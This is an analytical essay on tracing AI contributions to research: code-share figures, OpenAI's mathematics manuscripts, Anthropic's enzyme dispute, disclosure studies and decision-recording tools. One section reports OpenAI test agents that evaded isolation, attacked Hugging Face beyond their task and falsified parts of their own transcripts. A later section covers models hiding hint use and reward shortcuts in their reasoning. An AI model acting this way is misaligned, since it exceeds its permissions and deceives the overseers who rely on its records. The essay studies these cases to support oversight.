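### Lines written, changes merged and decisions made

Other companies report their figures in different units. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* summarises an account that Anthropic published in June 2026. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with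 AI as without it.

The gap between eight times and four times is a good reason not to measure progress by the amount of code. Anthropic says the figures probably overstate the gain, because more code isn't necessarily better code. If an agent solves a problem in 400 lines where a person would have used 100, it raises both the AI's share of the code and the total amount, even if the two programs do the same thing.

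The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI writes 75% of new code across Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and that developers review it. Meta has counted code changes instead. Its internal target for late 2025 was for 55% of changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted", according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. A change of 500 lines could presumably count as agent-assisted even if an agent fixed only one of them, so Meta's 55% and Google's 75% can't be compared, even roughly.

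Google has also published figures that are closer to a measure of quality. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads in benchmarks* reports that, according to the company, using Argon in its coding tool increased agents' code submissions by more than 35% and reduced rollbacks by nearly a third. A rollback undoes a change, usually because it caused a problem. But rollbacks don't measure whether an agent suggested a good experiment, because nobody has a reason to roll back flawless code written for a poor one.

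Decisions are harder to count than lines of code or merged changes, but engineers at Google have published one example that shows them. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe letting the model work unattended for 11 hours to find and fix whatever slowed down the software that Google gives developers for building agents. Reviewers accepted two of the model's optimisations and rejected four others. One of the accepted optimisations cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%.

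A count of lines would probably credit the model with nearly all of the new code. A count of merged changes would include the two accepted optimisations but omit the four rejected ones. A count of decisions would give a more mixed result, because the engineers chose the software and the goal, the model found the places to improve, and the engineers decided which proposals to keep. Weale and colleagues published the prompts, the files of rules that the model had to follow and the review decisions. This is close to the decision record that Trattner proposes, and much more informative than a percentage. However, their article is promotional and covers a single run, so it can't show how often Google's engineers review changes this carefully.

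Even when agents do nearly all the work, the decisions that people make beforehand can matter a great deal. Anthropic's June account also describes agents that worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving the problem in more than 800 hours of combined work, roughly ten times the researchers' working hours. But people had chosen the problem, and counting hours or lines of code would not show that contribution.

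### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

Mathematicians want to know what the model can do alone, so the human share of the work matters here. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This suggests that people did little to guide the proofs while the model was working, but it doesn't show what each prompt contained. Some prompts may have suggested a method instead of only stating the problem, and in those cases the mathematical ideas did not all come from the model.

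Given the total of 4,000 problems, readers can also calculate that the model made progress on about 9% of them, which they could not have done from the manuscripts alone. A complete record would include the other attempts and explain how OpenAI decided which results were good enough to post.

Software has checked part of the work. According to OpenAI's repository, cited in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, about 42% of the main results have versions in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of papers, rather than main results, have Lean code. OpenAI warns in its repository that some results without a Lean version could have problems.

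If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, but someone still has to confirm that it matches the statement in the paper. In a Lean version of another mathematical argument, one estimate used m+5 derivatives where the text had m+4. An AI system might also read "odd" as "prime", and Lean could still accept the result. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* explains that no algorithm can always detect such differences, so it recommends that a person make the decisions at four points: stating the claims before the work starts, reviewing how the software interpreted them, ruling on each mismatch and confirming borderline items in the final report. If OpenAI published who had compared each formal statement with its paper, readers would know which of the Lean proofs a person had checked this way.

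A similar record would make the three withdrawals more informative. If a mathematician read those manuscripts closely and missed the sign error, readers should have less confidence in that kind of check. If nobody read them, the other manuscripts without Lean proofs may be unread too.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate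 copying, but thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested.

In the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. If this is correct, it answers the suspicion that Copenhagen's data reached the search, but it doesn't address how much people guided the agents.

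The best evidence on that question would be the full transcripts of the search, including each agent's instructions and any messages people sent during the 21 hours. The transcripts would show whether someone told the agents to look near a particular family of genes. But a biologist could have narrowed the search weeks earlier, in a meeting or in trial runs that Anthropic didn't count as part of the 21 hours. Someone also had to pick the enzyme from whatever else the agents found. An investigator would therefore also need records of any trial runs, the team's planning notes and the complete list of candidates.

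In October, Mestre could only judge how much guidance was likely, which suggests that these records were not public. Publishing them all might be difficult, because they could reveal other unpublished candidates. Anthropic could still let an independent biologist read them and report how specific the instructions were. If it had also filed a hash of its search plan with a journal before the run, that biologist could confirm that nobody had edited the plan after the dispute began.

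The transcripts would be weaker evidence about copying, because a model could propose an idea it learned during training without any sign of where the idea came from. To test Anthropic's reply, an auditor would need records of what went into the training data and who had opened the Copenhagen conversations.

### What investigators learned from OpenAI's logs

Outsiders have read an AI company's internal transcripts in at least one case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spend six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that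 the agents had posted on an unsanctioned message board, and to about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their reasoning text.

The investigators used these records to establish facts that they could not have learned from final test scores alone. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 joined the attack. The order of events was also fairly clear. The main board began on 8 July, the attack began on 11 July, and many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators could also trace who had organised the work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks that originated with it.

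Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. They had unusually direct evidence, because they could read the agents' reasoning about whether to take part. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The motive is still an inference, because hundreds of agents may have had different motives, and many believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, which could have affected the reasons they wrote down.

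More seriously, that belief led the agents to research ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it strongly supports keeping a second record that the agent can't write to, as Dai and colleagues did in their tests.

Even genuine entries were easy to misread. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" to mean a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to the agent that had handed out so many assignments. Each transcript was extremely long, so they also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their estimate that about 60% of the messages at the height of the attack concerned Hugging Face depends on these agents' classifications.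 They still don't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the datasets missed a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* criticises the limits on the investigation, which had a seven-day window within events that lasted months and received much of its data in the last two days. These limits don't cast much doubt on the main counts, but they make it harder to say how the behaviour began.

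### What outside auditors can expect to see

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. They state that any removal of information important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

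The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, called for investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and for laws to require it after severe incidents.

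The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for future investigations to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and to need deep access to the company's systems.

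Outside auditors may soon become more common. In September 2026, six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports that the companies pledged stronger internal controls, monitoring and detection. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) adds that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

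As far as is publicly known, nobody has specified which records these auditors will see. They could receive full transcripts, as METR did, or only written policies and summaries. Under the deadlines, the companies may sign contracts with auditors a month before the standards exist. The companies will also choose the auditors, and the reported commitments don't settle whether an auditor may publish findings that a company dislikes. Since the accord concerns safety controls, auditors may have no reason to ask who proposed an experiment or a proof.

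If auditors had access to the sessions behind code changes, they could test a figure like DeepMind's 88% with fairly little work. They would agree with the company on what counts as steering, draw 200 changes at random and read the session behind each one. That would be enough to estimate the share to within about five percentage points. They could also count how many of the people who "steered" a change had made a real choice about it, and how many had only told the agent to continue.

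## What the record misses

An auditor who read every session that a company or laboratory had saved would still miss some of the ways AI shaped the work. Some AI use is never recorded. When it is, the record may not show what the AI changed, or may give the wrong reason for the change.

### Use that nobody records

Muellerklein's review of 547 environmental science papers found almost no record of which analytical approaches language models had suggested or what the researchers had done with those suggestions. Some teams may have had no suggestions to record, for instance if they used a model only to sort news articles by topic. But a team that let a model choose its statistical test could publish a paper that looks the same.

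Muellerklein also writes that researchers use AI 3 to 10 times as often as they formally disclose it, but gives no source for this range. Several studies allow a rough check:

| Where | Estimated use | Disclosed use | Use divided by disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 BMJ Group journals, 2024 | 28–76% of researchers | 5.7% of submissions | 5–13 |
| American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) journals, early 2025 | 36% of abstracts | 9% of submissions | 4 |
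| Papers in many fields, early 2025 | About 17% | 0.43% of papers | 40 |
| ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference | At most 100% | 64% of submissions | At most 1.6 |

The BMJ figures come from *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026), which compares 25,114 submissions with surveys of researchers. The comparison is loose because a researcher who says in a survey that they use AI may not have used it for a particular manuscript. But the manuscripts had more than eight authors on average, and any of them could have used it.

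Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that software the AACR used to detect AI-written text flagged only 0.22% of the abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms were rare. Missed cases may be more common. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged only 40% of the *JAMA Network Open* articles whose authors said they had used a language model, though some of those authors may have used it very lightly.

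The ratio of 40 comes from He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They found disclosures in only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and estimated AI use from the papers' wording. Their rate probably understates disclosure across journals. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, found disclosures in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025, and thinks He and Bu's rate was lower because their full texts were mostly open access. Cokyasar's sample included subscription articles, many from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate AI declaration. The disclosure rate in that sample was 7.0% at Elsevier and 1.3% at all other publishers combined.

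No single multiplier can be right. In the last row of the table, 64% of submissions disclose AI use, so the true figure can't be three times as high. A range of 3 to 10 is plausible for medical journals around 2024 and 2025, but the multiplier depends mostly on whether and where a journal asks about AI use.

Asking every author about AI use seems to solve the simplest part of the problem. ICLR made a section on AI use mandatory for its 2027 conference. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read this section in 160 submissions and found none whose authors reported using no AI.

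Nearly complete disclosure at a conference can still reveal little about what the AI influenced. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* analyses 13,867 disclosure statements from two computer science conferences. At ICLR 2026, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing the paper and 16.1% mentioned code. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the task for which 109 surveyed researchers considered disclosure most necessary. This may be because researchers use AI more for editing. But 95 submissions with no authors in common contained the same statement word for word, including the claim that the model had played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. The statement is therefore poor evidence of what any of these teams did.

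M. Varga's paper could contain that statement too. AI-detection software wouldn't expose it, because the assistant changed which samples the team analysed and may not have written any of the text.

### The price of honesty

Researchers have some reason not to disclose that they used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which more than 3,000 participants took part and put less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Trust fell whether or not participants had already suspected AI use. In the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Reimann adds that the effect also appeared among people who often used AI themselves.

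The penalty for disclosing AI use varies with the reader and the kind of text. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) collected 990 evaluations from 261 people. Disclosure generally made authors seem less trustworthy and less competent, but the drop was largest for personal and social writing, and smaller among readers who knew more about AI. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found an exception among readers with expertise in machine learning, who rated research abstracts higher when they knew whether a person, an AI system or both had written each one than when they had to guess.

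Researchers also depend on people who aren't experts. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports that in a representative UK survey of 1,465 people, 77% supported public funding for research in general, but only 42% supported it for research involving generative AI.

None of these studies tests whether a disclosure affects a paper's chances of acceptance, which is what matters most to many authors. Leysen and colleagues tested this, but with AI reviewers. They took 150 real ICLR submissions, replaced only the statement about AI use, and had six AI models rate the different versions. The table shows some of the changes in rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The models gave these ratings without writing a review first.

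| What the statement said AI did | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Planned and ran the experiments, with authors reviewing each step | −0.19 | −0.48 | −0.14 |
| Did all the work | −0.37 | −0.52 | −4.12 |

No model significantly penalised a paper for AI help with writing, code or research. Three of the six significantly penalised a paper whose experiments an agent had planned and run, and all six penalised one that AI had produced entirely. Flash's −0.14 was not statistically significant.

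Half a point can decide whether a paper near the cutoff is accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on a single AI review. Some accepted papers were rejected on a second review even though they hadn't changed. For reviewers whose penalty was significant, adding the agent statement raised the share of accepted papers later rejected by a further 8 to 18 percentage points.

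Real conferences use several reviewers, and most decisions still involve people, so these figures don't predict how many honest authors would lose out. The models also did little reasoning before they answered. But the pattern gives authors a clear incentive to mention AI and understate its role. Leysen and colleagues note that many real statements use words such as "assisted" or "helped", which fit almost any share of the work, even running every experiment.

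A private record would partly solve this problem, because reviewers would never see it. But researchers would have the same reason to leave things out if they expected the record to become public or if the head of their laboratory disapproved of AI. These gaps come from incentives, since the missing sessions could have been recorded, and the AI provider may still have a copy.

### Small choices inside a delegated task

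A researcher can record a session in full and still not know how many decisions the AI made in it. M. Varga wanted to know whether the treatment worked and asked the assistant to check the data. The assistant decided to look for outliers, measure distance from each group's own average, set the limit at 2.5 standard deviations, and propose dropping the samples instead of measuring them again. Varga specified none of these choices, but together they determined the p-value.

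*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in 638 real conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The researchers' software, CoTrace, breaks each conversation into goals and requirements. A goal is something the person and the AI are working to produce, such as a day's itinerary for New York. A requirement is a small, checkable condition, such as a rest stop after lunch.

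A language model then labels each action in the conversation. A "shaper" proposes goals, ideas or requirements, and an "executor" carries them out. For each requirement, the software adds up the influence of everything one side did in a given role:

contribution = sum of the influence scores of that side's actions in that role

Influence on a requirement can be direct or indirect. When M. Varga's request prompts the assistant to state a limit of 2.5 standard deviations, Varga's influence is indirect and the assistant's is direct. If a direct influence counts as 1 and an indirect one as 0.5, the assistant's share of the influence on that requirement is two-thirds and Varga's is one-third.

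Across the four kinds of task, the models did 11–26% of all goal shaping. They rarely set the overall goal, but they introduced many of the concrete requirements. Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of task with a second set of conversations, in which people worked with agents:

| Task | Requirements that the chatbot introduced | Requirements that the agent introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
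| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

CoTrace may miss some of the decisions agents make, because it finds requirements in what the two sides write to each other. If an agent puts a limit of 2.5 into its code without mentioning it, there may be no requirement to count. The counts therefore do not show that agents leave more of the decisions to people. In a simulation that supports this reading, Kim and colleagues made agents send a message before each action, and the agents' share of the requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. Having to write messages may have led the agents to make more choices, but it may also have led them to mention choices they would otherwise have made silently.

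Vague requests had an even larger effect. In simulations where a second model played the user, the assistant introduced 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the user gave only a general direction. "Check this for problems" is that kind of request. The assistants also fully carried out 35% of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them. The user could not accept or reject those requirements before they took effect, so an entry marked "accepted" would record a decision the user had not made.

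People don't seem to notice much of this. Ten participants planned a trip with a chatbot, rated their own contribution, and then rated it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their rating of how much of the work they had carried out fell by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Nine said the analysis had shown them something new. One participant agreed with the final plan but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The study was very small, and participants may have shifted their ratings towards the numbers they saw on the screen.

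The larger figures are also limited because they come from conversations that people chose to share through public links, and many involved models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues found the software's labels over 90% accurate when they checked a sample by hand.

A better record would help a lot here, because most small choices leave a trace in the transcript or the code. But the choices need a lot of attention. A 40-line script can contain dozens of them about missing values, averages and rounding, and nobody will write an entry for each. Readers may also disagree about what the choices mean. When two graduate students used CoTrace to review the same student's use of a chatbot for an assignment, one left the mark at 100 and the other reduced it to 0.

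### Options never shown, and the way the others look

An assistant also influences a decision through what it leaves out. If it offers M. Varga a choice between excluding 14 samples and excluding 20, Varga may choose carefully and write a sensible reason. The record will show that a human chose between two options, but keeping all 412 samples was not one of them.

Fuller logging would recover some missing options, such as the three exclusion rules that the assistant tried and didn't mention. But if the assistant never considered looking at the instrument log, there is nothing to recover. An auditor can think of options that the assistant should have offered, or ask another model for some, but no log can list everything that nobody thought of. Even a complete log would have this limit, which also applies to advice from people.

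The wording of an option also matters. Gautam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers think aloud as they used AI to explore literature and develop ideas. The AI's confident tone made it harder to see which answers needed the most checking. "A standard outlier rule" sounds like something a statistician has already approved. If the same rule had been described as "one of four rules I tried", M. Varga might have taken longer than a minute.

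Language editing, which many people consider the most harmless use of AI, may change how certain a claim sounds. Cokyasar compared the wording of engineering abstracts since March 2023 with the trend in earlier years. Words that soften a claim, such as "may" and "might", were 13% less common than expected, and words that strengthen one, such as "clearly", were 20% more common. In a sample of full articles, strengthening words also became more common, but softening words did not decline.

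These changes can't be attributed to AI with certainty, because there was no group of comparable authors without access to it. If AI did cause them, a disclosure of "light language editing" would be true but would hide a change in what the abstracts claim. If the team's record included the text from before and after the edit, a reader comparing the two would notice the change, because "the treatment may reduce the signal" and "the treatment clearly reduces the signal" are different findings.

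Changes in what the researcher believes are much harder to record. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found a similar shift among more than 2,500 people who wrote about issues such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Most participants didn't notice the bias in the suggestions, and warning them about it did not remove the effect.

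These assistants were biased on purpose, and the questions were matters of opinion. A researcher with data to check may be harder to sway, and an ordinary assistant may not lean consistently in any direction. Still, research includes many judgments that data don't settle, such as which explanation to test next.

A complete log of such a session would contain every suggestion and every word the person accepted. A reader could see that the suggestions leaned one way, but not whether the person already held that view. The experimenters could detect the shift only because they compared groups of people who had different assistants. M. Varga worked on the study once, with one assistant, so no such comparison is possible. Better logging can't remove this limit, although experiments with many researchers could show how large the effect usually is.

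### Misremembered ideas

When the log is missing, people rely on memory. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate that memory is. In the first session, 184 people thought of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and wrote a sentence about each one. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they reread the sentences and said whether they had produced the idea and the text themselves or with AI support.

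The table shows the estimated chance that someone correctly remembered where an idea came from, if they remembered working on it at all.

| Source of the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| Person | Person with AI | 64% |
| AI | Person | 38% |

When people had written a sentence themselves using the AI's idea, they correctly identified the source of the idea only 38% of the time. There were two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time, and people usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. When the idea was theirs but they had used AI to write the sentence, they credited the AI with the idea 36% of the time. They seem to have judged the source of an idea partly by who had put it into words.

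The difference is even larger when expressed as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The odds were 0.924 / 0.076, or about 12 to 1, for ideas that people had both thought of and written up alone. They were 95% lower for AI ideas that people wrote up themselves, at 0.377 / 0.623, or about 0.6 to 1.

People also overestimated their accuracy, by 12 percentage points for ideas and 6 for sentences. A researcher's confident answer about who thought of something is therefore not very strong evidence.

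Real research differs from this experiment in ways that could change the result in either direction. Each participant produced 40 ideas of about three words each, for problems that probably mattered little to them, and had to paste the AI's ideas instead of typing them. Someone who has worked on a study for a year may remember its turning points better. But a journal may ask about AI use many months after the work rather than one week, and by then the researcher may have had hundreds of conversations with the assistant.

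The exclusion of the 14 samples belongs in the worst row of the table. The assistant had the idea, and M. Varga wrote "we excluded 14 outliers using a standard rule" in the methods section. If nobody had kept a record, Varga could sincerely tell the journal a year later that the idea was the team's own.

This is the problem that a better record solves most completely. An entry from 12 May doesn't depend on what M. Varga remembers in September. The entry has to be about the idea, because recording who typed each sentence would repeat the same mistake. It also needs a reliable date, because a team that fills in missing entries just before submission will write down its false memories, and those entries will look the same as the real ones.

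### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Even if the assistant had written out its reasoning before it proposed the exclusion, that text might not have shown whether the p-value influenced its choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

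They also trained a model on tasks with a shortcut to a high score. The model learned to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the shortcut in less than 2% of its answers. An assistant that picks the exclusion rule with the lowest p-value would be taking a similar shortcut. These models are more than a year old, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones.

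Justifications that a model writes for other people have the same weakness. Leysen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which AI judges compared answers labelled with their supposed writers. The judges preferred answers attributed to an expert or a human over those attributed to an AI system, but their justifications didn't mention the label. The experiment with ICLR submissions illustrates why this matters for a log. Argon's penalty of 0.48 points is clear from the average over many identical papers, but nobody could identify it from one review.

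Stored reasoning is still useful, because finding an admission in it is much stronger evidence than finding none. If the assistant wrote "this rule brings the p-value below 0.05, so I'll propose it", a critic would need little other evidence. Suppose instead that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the p-value drove the choice, and finds no mention of it. If the model's reasoning mentions such an influence 25% of the time when there is one, and never when there isn't, the chance falls only to 43%. The missing mention is therefore weak evidence, about as weak as a missing "Assisted-by" line in the Linux kernel.

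A model may also write its reasoning with a reader in mind, as some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face may have done. A team that rewards assistants for reasoning that looks careful could get it without any change in the choices the assistants make.

For these reasons, a log should store the model's reasoning as text the model wrote at 14:05, and not copy it into the field that explains why the team excluded the samples. M. Varga's own reason also deserves some caution, since Varga may have accepted the proposal because it made the result significant, while sincerely believing that the rule was standard.

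A better way to find out what influences an assistant is to change one thing and see whether its answer changes. If the record contains the exact input and the model version is still available, the team could give the assistant the same 412 samples a hundred times with the real treatment groups and a hundred times with the groups shuffled at random. Suppose it proposed the rule with the lowest p-value in 80 of the runs with the real groups, and just as often with the shuffled groups, where any difference between the groups is due to chance. The team could then reasonably conclude that this assistant tends to choose rules for their p-values, whatever reasons it gives.

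Even this test would show only how the assistant tends to choose, not why it made the proposal that M. Varga received. The assistant might have picked the rule for its p-value in 80 runs out of 100 and for some better reason in the other 20, and the log cannot prove which reason applied on 12 May.

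## Whether recording keeps AI from shaping decisions unnoticed

A log can't refuse a bad suggestion. It can only help a person to refuse it, and several things have to go right first.

| What has to happen | How it could fail for the 14 samples |
|---|---|
| Someone, or some software, records the contribution | M. Varga gets the idea from a chatbot in another window, or the entry omits the three rejected rules |
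| A person reads the entry in time | The first reader is a critic, a year after publication |
| The reader can judge the suggestion | A biologist doesn't know whether 2.5 standard deviations is a sensible limit for this instrument |
| The decision can still change | The head of the laboratory has already submitted the paper |

If each of these four works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the log would stop 41% of bad suggestions (0.8^4). Perfect recording alone would raise this only to 51% (0.8^3).

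A log could also help even if no one reads it. If M. Varga knows at 14:06 that a sceptical colleague may read the entry, Varga might look at the samples before accepting. Whether this happens depends on how people behave when they expect to have to justify their decisions, which psychologists have studied for decades.

### Reading an entry and judging it

Software can help people read entries in time by holding work until someone accepts it, as Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite designed theirs to do. But if agents produce entries faster than the reviewer can clear them, a backlog grows, and someone will be tempted to accept it in bulk.

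Judging is harder, even for experts who have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. Real products may be wrong less often, but these radiologists could see the images and were trained to read them, whereas M. Varga didn't open the instrument log.

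The effort of checking matters too. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Longer explanations may not help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A useful entry for the outliers would therefore show the 14 values next to the matching lines of the instrument log, rather than three paragraphs on the theory of outliers, which a reader could check only by knowing the theory.

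A reader who follows every link still has to judge whether the reason at the end is a good one. For the line of code that drops the samples, that reason is "a standard outlier rule". *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a definition of traceability in software as the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing", and argues that nothing in the traced record settles whether an element has done so.

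### Whether having to justify a choice helps

People relied too much on automation before chatbots existed. *Automation*, a NASA report by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students still performed better overall with the aid, which is part of why over-reliance is hard to fix.

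Telling people they will have to answer for their work has had mixed effects on such errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect among professional pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more, but that comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. In a later experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that those who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors.

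*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the wider research on judgment and explains much of this inconsistency. Accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thought when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their conclusions. These conditions are demanding, and Tetlock's summary in The Atlantic is that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

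Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how people respond to accountability under different conditions. People who knew their audience's views, and had not yet committed themselves, moved towards those views, while people who didn't know them thought in more complex ways. Those who had already taken a position put their effort into defending it. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's earlier work, adds that people who must explain a decision that has turned out badly tend to look for ways to rationalise it.

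An ordinary research log does rather poorly by these standards. M. Varga fills in the reason after accepting the proposal, when people defend what they have already decided. The most likely reader is the head of the laboratory, who would prefer a significant result. The entry would be more useful if Varga had to write the reason before accepting the proposal, for a statistician with no stake in the outcome. This is an inference from these experiments, since none of them involved a log of AI contributions and most predate generative AI.

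Warnings are an easier alternative, but the evidence on them is also mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which people picked up less of an AI system's bias when they had been told that it makes errors. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warnings didn't stop biased writing suggestions from shifting people's opinions. Adding a warning to the log template takes almost no effort, but a team shouldn't rely on it.

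### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time.

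In one forcing design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
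|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers on questions the AI got wrong. But people with no AI still did much better on those questions, and people in the forcing designs followed almost half of the wrong suggestions.

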